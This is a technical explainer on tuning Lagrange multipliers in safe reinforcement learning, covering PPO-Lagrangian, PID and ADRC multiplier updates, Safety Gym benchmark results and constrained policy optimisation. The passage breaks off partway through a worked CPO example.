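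The choice of optimiser makes a bigger difference. OmniSafe lets the user choose any optimiser in PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit, to adjust $\lambda$, and set an optional upper limit on its value. Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, divides each step by a running estimate of how large recent slopes have been. Its first step is about $\eta$ however far the cost exceeds the limit, so $\lambda$ would go from 1 to about 1.035, rather than to 1.525 as with the plain step. A mean cost of 400 would produce the same first step as a mean cost of 40. Two papers that report $\eta = 0.035$ may therefore have used penalties that respond at very different speeds. The update in another library, FSRL, has three coefficients and reduces to the plain step when the user sets two of them to zero.

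### Why the multiplier has to be slow

The update adjusts $\lambda$ based on the measured cost, which indicates whether the current penalty is strong enough only if the policy has had time to respond to it. If $\lambda$ changes too fast, it keeps rising while the policy is still adjusting to the previous increase. By the time the cost falls to the limit, the penalty is far too high, and the agent is overcautious until $\lambda$ comes back down. The resulting swings are the best-known weakness of these methods.

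Convergence proofs handle this by giving each part of the system its own time scale. Let the step sizes at update $k$ be $a_k$ for the critics, $b_k$ for the policy and $\eta_k$ for the multiplier. The standard conditions are that each sequence has an infinite sum, that its squares have a finite sum, and that

$$\frac{b_k}{a_k} \to 0 , \qquad \frac{\eta_k}{b_k} \to 0 .$$

The choices $a_k = k^{-0.6}$, $b_k = k^{-0.8}$ and $\eta_k = k^{-1}$ satisfy all of them. An infinite sum means the steps can cover any distance, and a finite sum of squares means the noise eventually dies out. The ratios ensure that the policy is almost fixed while the critics adjust, and that $\lambda$ is almost fixed while the policy adjusts. At each moment, the policy is then close to solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*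 (2024) describes the same ordering for a method that learns a separate multiplier for every state. That method converges with probability 1, but only to a locally optimal policy, which small changes cannot improve.

Practical settings are quite different from those in the proofs. Spoor and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for the policy and 0.035 for the multiplier, even though the multiplier is meant to change more slowly. The two rates are not comparable, because one applies to the weights of a large network and the other to a single number, and the policy went through 20 rounds of updates for every step of $\lambda$. The rates alone therefore don't show how quickly behaviour changes compared with the penalty, which is what matters. Implementations also tend to keep $\eta$ constant, so the proofs do not strictly cover them.

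The cost also has to be measured under the current policy. PPO does this by collecting a new batch for each update. Algorithms that reuse old data can update the policy after every step in the environment. In preliminary experiments for *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, frequent updates to $\lambda$ based on data from earlier policies caused significant overshoot. Keeping the policy fixed while collecting fresh data avoids this problem, but the agent then learns less from each step.

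Adjusting the multiplier slowly also has a drawback. Stooke and colleagues point out that when the multiplier lags behind the policy, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Safety Gym and the 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym partly to measure how well such algorithms work. It has three robots. Point moves in a plane and can only turn and drive forwards or backwards, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controlled joints each. The three tasks are reaching a series of goals, pressing the right button among several, and pushing a box to a series of targets.

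The obstacles are hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has an empty version for debugging and two versions with obstacles, one much denser than the other. The versions with obstacles provide 18 environments for testing safety. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

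Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average return, the average cost of an episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. The first two describe the policy at the end of training, and the cost rate describes training as a whole. With a limit of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost of a training episode was within the limit. They concede that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady run is clearly preferable.

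They compared five algorithms. PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), had no constraint. The others were Lagrangian versions of these two and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which works out a new penalty from scratch at every policy update. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as percentages of unconstrained PPO's scores. Excess cost counts only cost above the limit, so a cautious result in one environment cannot cancel a violation in another.

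| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |

The Lagrangian versions removed at least 97% of the excess cost but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but also well over half of the excess cost. This surprised the researchers, because the paper that introduced CPO had reported the opposite ranking. They attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors and inferred that Safety Gym was harder than the environments CPO had been tested on before.

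The Lagrangian agents did much worse at some tasks than the averages suggest. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return with the Point robot but only 5% with Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero to three decimal places. Unconstrained agents learned to walk and score well with Doggo, so the difficulty was learning to walk safely. Both Lagrangian agents had about 2% of PPO's excess cost, but an agent can also keep its cost low by making no progress on the task.

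The comparison used three seeds per environment and settings the researchers tuned by hand. They warned that the results did not show the best each algorithm could do.

### What Safety-Gymnasium changed

Safety Gym depended on a software package that was no longer maintained after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on current software and added robots, vision-based tasks, tasks for several agents, and running tasks with a speed limit. They also changed the Point and Car robots to stop them shaking, so scores from the two suites are not directly comparable. The same release included SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms.

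Ji and colleagues' results make the 2019 ranking look much less settled. On 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on six, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each exceeded it on twelve. On six running tasks, CPO never exceeded the limit, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it once and TRPO-Lagrangian twice. The earlier contrast, in which Lagrangian methods kept to the limit and CPO did not, still holds for PPO-Lagrangian on navigation, but not in general. PPO-Lagrangian's cost also swung more than CPO's during training, with more episodes far above the limit and more far below it.

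Differences in the code may be part of the explanation. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with other implementations of the same algorithms, including the one OpenAI released alongside Safety Gym. The table gives the cost on four navigation tasks as a multiple of the limit, so any value above 1 is a violation.

| Task | CPO, OpenAI code | CPO, SafePO | PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI code | PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO |
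|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Car, goals | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Point, buttons | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Point, goals | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.50 |

CPO's cost was about a third to a half lower with SafePO's newer code, though it still exceeded every limit. On the last task, PPO-Lagrangian was safer than CPO with OpenAI's code but less safe with SafePO's. If two implementations of one algorithm can differ as much as two different algorithms, a small gap in a benchmark table is weak evidence about the methods.

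Doggo remained difficult. On the three tasks inherited from Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit but earned less than a tenth of PPO's return. It did much better on the running tasks, where it reduced cost by 98% but also reduced reward by 45%.

### Guarantees during training and at convergence

PPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee that any particular policy used during training meets the limit. In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) measured the share of policies used during training that exceeded the limit on 12 Safety Gym tasks. For PPO-Lagrangian, the share ranged from 34% to 90% and averaged 54%. For unconstrained PPO, it was at least 98%. One would expect a share of about half from a rule that pushes cost down when it is above the limit and lets it rise when it is below.

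The plain update does bound the average cost over a whole run. Each step raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta(\bar{C}_k - d)$, where $\bar{C}_k$ is the mean cost of batch $k$. Adding up $K$ steps and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{C}_k - d \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta K} .$$

The runs by Spoor and colleagues lasted 35 million steps in batches of 20,000, or 1,750 updates. If $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 10 over such a run with $\eta = 0.035$, the average cost could exceed the limit by at most 0.15. If it rose to 1,000, the bound would be about 16, which is little use with a limit of 25. The bound is therefore useful only if the policy responds to the penalty well enough to keep $\lambda$ from growing too large. The derivation doesn't hold with an adaptive optimiser or a ceiling on $\lambda$.

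*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) analyses the same kind of average for multi-agent systems, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. It assumes that some policy keeps every cost below its limit by a fixed margin, and that each policy update comes within a bounded distance of the best possible one for the current multipliers. The second assumption is hard to check for a neural network.

The average cost over training can match the limit even when no single policy's cost does. Suppose the delivery agent has a limit of 1 and always switches to the best route for the current $\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.1$, each update after a fast trip raises $\lambda$ by 0.3, and each update after a slow trip lowers it by 0.1. Once $\lambda$ is near 1, the agent goes fast about one time in four, so its average cost is 1. But training has produced only two policies, one with a cost of 4 and one with a cost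 of 0, and the latest policy, if deployed, will be one of them. PPO's small updates make these jumps smaller but don't rule them out.

Guarantees about the final policy hold only under the assumptions of the convergence proofs, including shrinking step sizes and well-separated time scales. In practice, the final policy's cost is often close to the limit even without them. In the experiments by Spoor and colleagues, the worst of the plain rule's four violations was an average cost of 27.75 against a limit of 25. Single runs varied much more. On one running task with the same limit, the ten runs had an average cost of 22.3 with a standard deviation of 15.1, so a single run could easily have produced a policy well over the limit.

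## Tuning the penalty

Cost often swings in practice. In most of the Safety Gym environments where Stooke and colleagues used the plain multiplier update, cost either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. To address this, they borrowed a method from control engineering that replaces the single step size with three. The starting value of $\lambda$, any cap on it, the scale of the rewards, the batch size and the limit itself also affect training.

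### Why cost overshoots

Apart from the floor at zero, the plain update sets $\lambda$ to its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past differences between cost and limit. The penalty therefore depends on the whole history of training, as Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) point out in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. If cost stays above the limit for a long time, the sum grows large, and it starts to shrink only once cost falls below the limit.

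Suppose four successive batches have mean costs of 45, 35, 25 and 15, the limit is 25, the step size is 0.05, and $\lambda$ starts at zero. The costs differ from the limit by 20, 10, 0 and −10, so the running sum is 20, 30, 30 and 20, and $\lambda$ is 1.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.0. In the third batch the cost equals the limit, but the penalty is at its peak. In the fourth, the agent is 10 below the limit and faces the same penalty as when it was 20 above. Cost keeps falling until the sum has shrunk enough that the reward outweighs the penalty. Cost can then climb well past the limit before the sum builds up again.

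If the excess cost follows a regular wave, its running sum follows the same wave a quarter of a cycle later. Stooke and colleagues found this lag in training runs with Doggo.

The equations of training show where the wave comes from. Take a policy with a single parameter $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the negative of the return and $g(x)$ the excess cost. In continuous time, gradient training follows

$$\dot{x} = -f'(x) - \lambda\, g'(x) , \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha\, g(x) ,$$

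where $\alpha$ is the multiplier's step size. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{x} + \bigl(f'' + \lambda g''\bigr)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\, g' = 0 .$$

This equation describes a mass on a spring, where the term in brackets is the friction and $\alpha$ sets the spring's stiffness. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that if the friction is positive, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate on the way. The equation is only a rough guide because real training adds noise and delays, and the limit is an inequality.

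The problem is worse when a network learns a separate multiplier for each state, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Engineers have long used PID controllers to hold a quantity at a target. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three signals such a controller combines. The plain multiplier update uses only the integral, which is the running sum. Stooke and colleagues added the other two:

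$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\bigr) ,$$

where, after each batch,

$$\Delta = \bar{C} - d , \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I + \Delta) , \qquad \partial = \max(0,\, \bar{C} - \bar{C}_{\text{prev}}) .$$

The three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are constants that the designer chooses. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the plain update.

**The proportional term** depends only on the current excess, so it raises the penalty as soon as cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as cost drops below the limit. The table repeats the example with $K_I = 0.05$ and adds a proportional term with the same gain.

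| Mean cost | Excess | Running sum | $\lambda$, sum only | $\lambda$, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 35 | 10 | 30 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 0 | 30 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 15 | −10 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The penalty is now twice as high in the first batch and half as high in the last. In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength $\beta$ adds $\beta\, g'(x)^2$ to the friction. The added friction is never negative, so it can only damp the swings.

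**The integral term** is still necessary. If cost held steady at the limit, the other two terms would both be zero, so without the integral term there would be no penalty and cost would rise again.

**The derivative term** raises the penalty when cost increases, even below the limit. Suppose a fifth batch has a mean cost of 20, which is still within the limit. The running sum falls to 15, so the first two terms give $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. With $K_D = 0.05$, the rise from 15 to 20 adds 0.25, bringing the penalty to 0.75. Falls in cost count as zero, so the term never pushes the agent to become less safe.

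The equal gains in this example work because cost changes so much from one batch to the next. In real training, a swing in cost can last for hundreds of updates. If cost has been 10 above the limit for 100 updates, the summed excess is 1,000 and the current excess is 10, so with equal gains the proportional term supplies about 1% of the penalty. Stooke and colleagues used a proportional gain 100 times as large as the integral gain in one of their main demonstrations.

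In one demonstration, the Doggo robot pressed buttons under cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With an integral gain of $K_I = 0.01$ and no proportional term, costs and returns oscillated. Adding a proportional gain of $K_P = 1$ damped the oscillations without much loss of return.

The researchers then varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude. On a Doggo navigation task with a limit of 50, larger values made the swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but also lowered return. With a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1, most swings shrank to the level of the noise for any $K_I$ above 0.0001, and return stayed fairly high for any $K_I$ below 0.1. The proportional term also reduced the total excess cost over a training run in all four environments where they measured it, which covered all three robots, over most of the range of $K_I$.

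The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the button task. In two other tests, the researchers raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for Point and from 50 to 100 for Car. With the derivative term, cost rose more gradually towards the new limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

The researchers tuned the gains behind these results by hand, with four runs per setting in the sweeps. *Sauté RL* (2022), from another group, found no significant difference between PID control and the plain update with TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which Car drives to goals, PID control had a slightly lower mean cost during training, 13.7 against 16.7, but a higher 99th percentile, 83 against 64. On a robot-arm task, no Lagrangian method converged.

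Sohrabi and colleagues tested the idea outside reinforcement learning, on a classification problem for which they knew the correct multipliers. They tuned several update rules and ran each for 5,000 steps. Only their own version of the proportional-integral rule, which smooths the proportional term, reached the correct values. Plain ascent, momentum (a standard way to speed up the training of a network) and Adam all oscillated. Plain ascent already carries past violations forward too much, and momentum and Adam also carry them forward.

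*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that, when training alternates single gradient steps, the proportional-integral rule is equivalent to methods that add a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian.

### Step size and noisy costs

A larger $K_I$ reduced the swings, even though the usual advice is to adjust the multiplier slowly. In the spring equation, a larger step size means a stiffer spring, which makes the swings faster and smaller. But the larger $K_I$ hurt the return. When Stooke and colleagues set $K_I$ to 0.1 without a proportional term, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and whenever it was near the top, the agent learned almost nothing about its task. Adding a proportional term to a much smaller $K_I$ of 0.001 kept the weight fairly steady, so the agent could learn from the reward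 at every update.

A student project, *Safety First* by Bradie, Haas and colleagues, also found that a fast multiplier can lower return. They trained a simulated car with PPO-Lagrangian under a cost limit of 100 and tried multiplier step sizes of 0.035, 0.0035 and 0.00035. The default of 0.035 kept the car from earning a positive return. With either smaller step size, the car earned more and still brought its cost down to the limit by the end of training. In an earlier test, the slower multiplier let the agent run up high costs at the start, which is acceptable only if accidents during training don't matter.

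One problem with a fast multiplier is that it reacts to noise. For the earlier policy, which has a cost of 5 in 95% of episodes and 400 in the rest, the mean cost of a 30-episode batch has a standard deviation of about 16. With a proportional gain of 0.05, this moves $\lambda$ by about 0.8 from batch to batch, although the policy has not changed. The derivative term is more sensitive to noise because it compares two noisy means. Since it ignores falls in cost, noise in it can only raise the penalty. The running sum can shrink to compensate, but not below zero.

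Smoothing is one of two ways to reduce the noise. For the proportional term, Stooke and colleagues used a running average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update, and they measured increases in cost over 15 updates instead of one. But smoothing brings back some of the delay that the extra terms are there to remove, since the data in such a running average have a mean age of 19 updates.

Collecting more episodes per update also reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many episodes. Bradie and colleagues first used 1,024 steps per update, barely more than one 1,000-step episode. When they raised this to 20,000 and kept the total amount of training about the same, PPO-Lagrangian's return under a limit of 100 rose from less than 5 to about 10, and TRPO-Lagrangian's rose from less than 5 to between 10 and 25. They considered this their most effective change. Larger batches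 also improve the policy update itself, so a steadier penalty may not be the main reason for the gains. Most of their experiments used a single seed.

Noise also makes dual restarts unreliable. A dual restart is a simple fix for overshoot that resets $\lambda$ to zero as soon as cost is below the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues object that this requires knowing exactly whether the constraint holds. For the policy above, more than half of all batches would look safe under a limit of 25, and each would trigger a reset.

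### Starting value and cap

Stooke and colleagues started $\lambda$ at 0, while Spoor and colleagues started it at 1. Starting low lets the agent learn its task first but causes a burst of violations. Starting high limits the burst but may teach the agent to stay still, in which case it collects little experience of doing the task safely.

A cap on $\lambda$ keeps it from accumulating to a value that takes too long to come back down. Suppose a new agent's cost stays 20 above the limit for 100 updates. With a step size of 0.05 and a start at zero, $\lambda$ reaches 100. If cost then settles at 10 below the limit, $\lambda$ falls by 0.5 per update and takes 190 updates to get back to 5, and the agent is overcautious during that time.

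Spoor and colleagues set a cap of 100 for their PID runs, which has little effect because the reward's weight is already below 1% at that point. A cap of 10 would leave the reward with a weight of 9%. But a cap that is too low is worse than none. With a cap of 0.9, the delivery agent with the two routes would always take the fast route and permanently exceed its limit.

### The scale of reward and cost

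The correct multiplier depends on the units of the reward. If the delivery agent's rewards are in cents instead of dollars, the fast route earns 1,000 and the slow route 600, and the correct multiplier rises from 1 to 100. With a step size of 0.1, each fast trip raises $\lambda$ by 0.3. Starting from zero, $\lambda$ passes 1 after four fast trips and 100 after 334, so the agent breaks the limit for about 80 times as long even though only the units have changed.

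The balance can also shift within a single run, as the agent gets better at earning rewards. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost part of each policy update by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_r \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert} , \qquad \text{update direction} = \frac{\nabla J_r - \lambda\,\beta\,\nabla J_c}{1+\lambda} .$$

With the correction, reward and cost affect the policy equally at $\lambda = 1$, whatever their units, so 1 is a natural starting value. The researchers tested the correction on a Point navigation task with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three training runs looked very different without it but nearly identical when it was applied with the same gains.

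The correction changes the penalty per unit of cost, measured in return, from $\lambda$ to $\lambda\beta$, so multipliers from runs with and without it are not comparable. The ratio also becomes very large when the agent rarely incurs cost, because the cost gradient is then close to zero. Stooke and colleagues smooth the ratio over successive updates, which reduces these jumps.

### Moving the limit during training

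A designer can also change the limit during training. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues start with a strict limit and relax it towards the real one, having noticed that agents with lower limits produced smaller bursts of cost early in training. In one version of their method, called Simmer, a proportional-integral controller adjusts the limit. It raises the limit when measured cost is well below a planned schedule and lowers it when cost is above the schedule, by no more than a fixed amount each time. If the integral gain is too large, the limit may oscillate. The method also assumes that the agent can do the task under every limit on the schedule, including the strictest.

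In the tests by Bradie and colleagues, Simmer kept a running humanoid's cost steadier than PPO-Lagrangian did. On the car task, however, its TRPO version kept cost near 50 regardless of the limit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) move the limit in the opposite direction in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Their temporary limit starts at the agent's current cost $C_0$ and tightens smoothly:

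$$r(t) = d + \bigl[(C_0 - d)(1 + c_r t) + \dot{C}_0\, t\bigr]\, e^{-c_r t} ,$$

where $\dot{C}_0$ is the rate at which cost is changing at the start and $c_r$ sets the speed. If cost starts at 85 and is steady, the final limit is 25 and $c_r = 0.1$, the temporary limit is about 69 after 10 updates, 49 after 20 and 27 after 50. The multiplier thus never faces a large excess all at once, so it has less reason to overshoot.

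Starting with a strict limit makes sense when early accidents do real damage and the agent can still learn under that limit. Otherwise, starting with a loose one is less likely to hinder learning. Neither paper compares the two approaches.

### A controller that estimates disturbances

The moving limit is one half of the method by Zhang and colleagues. The other half comes from active disturbance rejection control, or ADRC, an engineering technique that estimates whatever is pushing a system off course and cancels it. They treat cost as an object whose acceleration is $f - \lambda$, where $f$ lumps together everything apart from the penalty, such as the pull of the reward, changes in the policy and noise. An observer, which is a small running calculation, estimates $f$ from recent costs, and the controller adds the estimate to the penalty. Substituting the observer into the controller gives

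$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)\, e + \omega k_p \int e \, dt + (k_d + \omega)\, \dot{e} - \ddot{r} , \qquad e = C - r .$$

This is a PID controller with a moving limit, a small correction for that movement, and gains linked by one number, $\omega$, which sets how fast the observer reacts. The researchers prove that the simplified model is stable when $\omega$ is above a lower bound, which they estimate from costs during training. The guarantee applies only to the simplified model and does not cover single episodes.

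The method was compared with the plain update and PID control in Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table shows the results with PPO for two wheeled robots. The middle columns give the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit.

| Task | Plain update | PID | ADRC | Average cost with ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 90% | 85% | 50% | 34.2 |
| Car, circle | 47% | 53% | 21% | 18.9 |
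| Car, goals | 65% | 62% | 35% | 22.0 |
| Car, push | 68% | 62% | 42% | 29.2 |
| Racecar, buttons | 97% | 97% | 81% | 59.1 |
| Racecar, circle | 58% | 57% | 40% | 35.7 |
| Racecar, goals | 81% | 72% | 47% | 30.1 |
| Racecar, push | 58% | 71% | 47% | 29.4 |

ADRC did best on every task, with 17% to 54% fewer violating episodes than the plain update. PID control was only slightly better than the plain update on most tasks and clearly worse on two. Even with ADRC, average cost over training was above the limit on six of the eight tasks. With another learning algorithm, DDPG, agents trained under each of the three rules broke the limit in about 99% of episodes on the Car button task.

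Some of the improvement comes from extra caution. On a hopping task with TRPO, ADRC cut the share of episodes that violated the limit from 39% with PID control to 1%. However, average cost was 12, less than half the limit, and return was 25% lower.

On the Racecar goal task, the full method broke the limit in 33% of episodes, compared with 79% for PID control. Removing the moving limit raised the full method's figure to 65%, and removing the observer's gain raised it to 54%. The moving limit therefore seems to matter most, and a designer could add it to an ordinary PID controller.

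When the researchers set $k_p$ to 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on the same task, the share of violating episodes was 70%, 33% and 20%. These results don't fully support the paper's presentation of ADRC as a way to avoid delicate tuning. All three values did better than PID control, for which the researchers used the same gains on every task.

### The return-cost frontier

A return-cost frontier plots the return achievable at each level of cost, which helps in judging an update rule. For the two routes, it is a straight line from a return of 6 at zero cost to a return of 10 at a cost of 4. The frontier's slope is the return gained per unit of extra permitted cost, so tightening the limit reduces return more where the frontier is steep.

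Spoor and colleagues (October 2025, revised March 2026) used their sweep of 25 fixed multipliers to estimate frontiers for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The Point robot navigates in four tasks, and a legged robot runs under a speed limit in the other four. The frontiers had quite different shapes. When Point circled an area, return rose steeply until cost reached about 20, then levelled off. The frontier for the button task was nearly straight. The frontier for the Hopper, a one-legged robot, was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

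Where the frontier is straight, as with the two routes, a tiny change in a fixed multiplier can move the agent from one end of the stretch to the other. The estimated frontiers show what PPO found with these settings, which can fall short of what is achievable. The Hopper's estimate must fall short in its flat middle stretch, because an operator can choose at random between two trained policies before each episode, so a true frontier can't become steeper as cost rises. In a smaller test on the circle task, the soft actor-critic algorithm gave a different frontier and a worse trade-off.

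The researchers then compared three ways to set the multiplier under two limits per task: a fixed value chosen from the sweep, the plain update, and PID control. This brought the total to 2,480 runs. The table gives average cost over the last 5% of training, with the standard deviation across ten seeds. Bold figures exceed the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed | Plain update | PID | Highest return within the limit |
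|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.9 ± 2.6 | 9.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 4.0 | Fixed |
| Circle | 25 | 4.8 ± 3.9 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 23.4 ± 6.6 | PID |
| Goal | 10 | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | **27.5 ± 2.1** | Plain |
| Goal | 25 | **25.5 ± 1.8** | **25.5 ± 0.6** | **30.8 ± 2.0** | None |
| Button | 10 | **11.4 ± 2.1** | 7.8 ± 1.5 | **15.6 ± 4.3** | Plain |
| Button | 25 | 14.1 ± 4.9 | **26.7 ± 2.3** | 24.9 ± 8.4 | PID |
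| Push | 10 | **11.9 ± 2.4** | 8.9 ± 3.7 | **10.7 ± 2.3** | Plain |
| Push | 25 | **28.1 ± 5.9** | **25.4 ± 2.4** | 20.4 ± 3.3 | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 ± 6.3 | 24.5 ± 6.2 | **26.6 ± 15.7** | Plain |
| Hopper | 400 | **428.9 ± 198.8** | 357.8 ± 35.0 | 347.5 ± 45.0 | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3.0 ± 3.8 | 22.6 ± 5.6 | **29.8 ± 12.7** | Plain |
| Walker2d | 400 | **410.2 ± 318.6** | 381.7 ± 59.0 | **417.8 ± 25.4** | Plain |
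| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 16.8 ± 28.3 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 283.8 ± 427.6 | 315.4 ± 190.7 | 387.0 ± 62.4 | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | **27.8 ± 5.0** | 18.6 ± 7.6 | PID |
| Ant | 400 | **506.3 ± 295.6** | 323.5 ± 162.7 | 376.7 ± 132.1 | Plain |

No method was best in all sixteen cases. The plain update came first in seven, PID control in six and a fixed multiplier in two. The best method often changed with the limit, even on the same task. On the Goal task with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. PID control had an average cost of 30.84, which is 23% over. The other two averaged 25.48 and 25.52, about 2% over, which would hardly matter in practice.

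These results are weak evidence about PID control in general, because the researchers tested only one setting, $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ with no derivative term. They call it the most common practical choice. With equal gains, the proportional term contributes almost nothing after a long excess. At an excess of 10, the integral term adds 0.001 to $\lambda$ per update, while a plain step of 0.035 times the excess would add 0.35. The setting is in effect a very slow version of the plain update. The Goal results are consistent with this. Average cost under PID control was about 27 with a limit of 10 and 31 with a limit of 25, so the limit seems to have had little effect. A fair test would use a much larger proportional gain.

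The variation between seeds may matter more to a designer than the choice of rule. On the Button task with a limit of 25, PID control kept the average cost just within the limit, at 24.85, but the standard deviation was 8.39. If the costs of single runs follow a bell curve, almost half would exceed the limit. For nine runs in ten to end below it, the average would have to be about 14. For the Ant at the same limit, the fixed multiplier kept cost near zero, but the average return was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so some runs must have performed very badly.

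Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. The frontier shows how much reward the agent would lose. On the circle task, tightening the limit loses little reward if the limit is 150 and a lot if it is 20. They recommend testing any update rule at two or more limits per task, with at least one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flat part.

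### Symptoms and remedies

Most bad settings can be recognised from plots of cost, return and $\lambda$. Tuning cannot remove one kind of oscillation. When two very different policies have the same penalised return at the correct multiplier, training can switch between them at any gain.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost swings around the limit, and $\lambda$ peaks as cost comes back down to it | The penalty depends only on the sum of past violations | Add a proportional term with a gain well above the integral gain |
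| $\lambda$ jumps between extremes and return is low | The step size is too large, or cost estimates are too noisy | Use a smaller step, more episodes per update, or smoothing |
| Cost stays above the limit while $\lambda$ creeps upwards | The step size is too small for the length of training | Use a larger step or a higher starting value |
| $\lambda$ sits at its cap and cost is still too high | The cap is too low, or no policy can meet the limit | Raise the cap, then train on cost alone to see how low it can go |
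| Cost stays far below the limit long after early violations | The sum has grown too large to run down quickly | Cap $\lambda$, or start with a looser limit and tighten it |
| The agent does nothing from the start | The starting value or step size is too high, or the limit is too strict | Lower them, or begin with a looser limit |
| Cost shoots up early in training | $\lambda$ starts near zero and reacts late | Start higher, add a derivative term, or begin with a stricter limit |
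| Settings fail on a new task or after a change of units | Reward and cost are on a different scale | Rescale the cost gradient to match the reward gradient |
| The average over seeds meets the limit but many runs do not | Runs vary too much for an average right at the limit | Train with a stricter limit and test each policy before use |

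## Other ways to enforce a limit

Tuning can shorten the multiplier's delay but cannot remove it, because the penalty still depends on the costs of past batches. A single multiplier also has to work for every state the agent can reach. Most alternatives address one of these weaknesses. Some compute the penalty from scratch at every update or make it grow with the violation. Others show the agent how much of its allowance is left, or learn a different penalty for each state.

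### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, did without a running multiplier. Their algorithm, CPO, solves a small constrained problem at every update:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d , \qquad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta .$$

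The states come from episodes run with the current policy $\pi_k$, and the actions come from the candidate policy $\pi$. The first condition uses the cost advantages to predict the candidate's cost. This prediction is reliable only near the current policy, so the second condition keeps the candidate inside a "trust region" around that policy by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

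Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO therefore treats return and cost as linear in the change $x$ to the network's parameters:

$$\max_{x} \; g_r^{\top} x \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + g_c^{\top} x \le 0 , \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^{\top} H x \le \delta .$$

Here $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of return and cost, $e$ is the current cost minus the limit, and the matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. When a solution exists, it has the form $x = \frac{1}{\mu} H^{-1}(g_r - \nu g_c)$. $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, but CPO calculates it from scratch each time.

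In a simple example, a policy has two parameters and is updated in steps of length at most 1. Raising the first parameter by one unit adds 2 to the return and 1 to the cost. Raising the second by one unit adds 1 to the return and does not change the cost.

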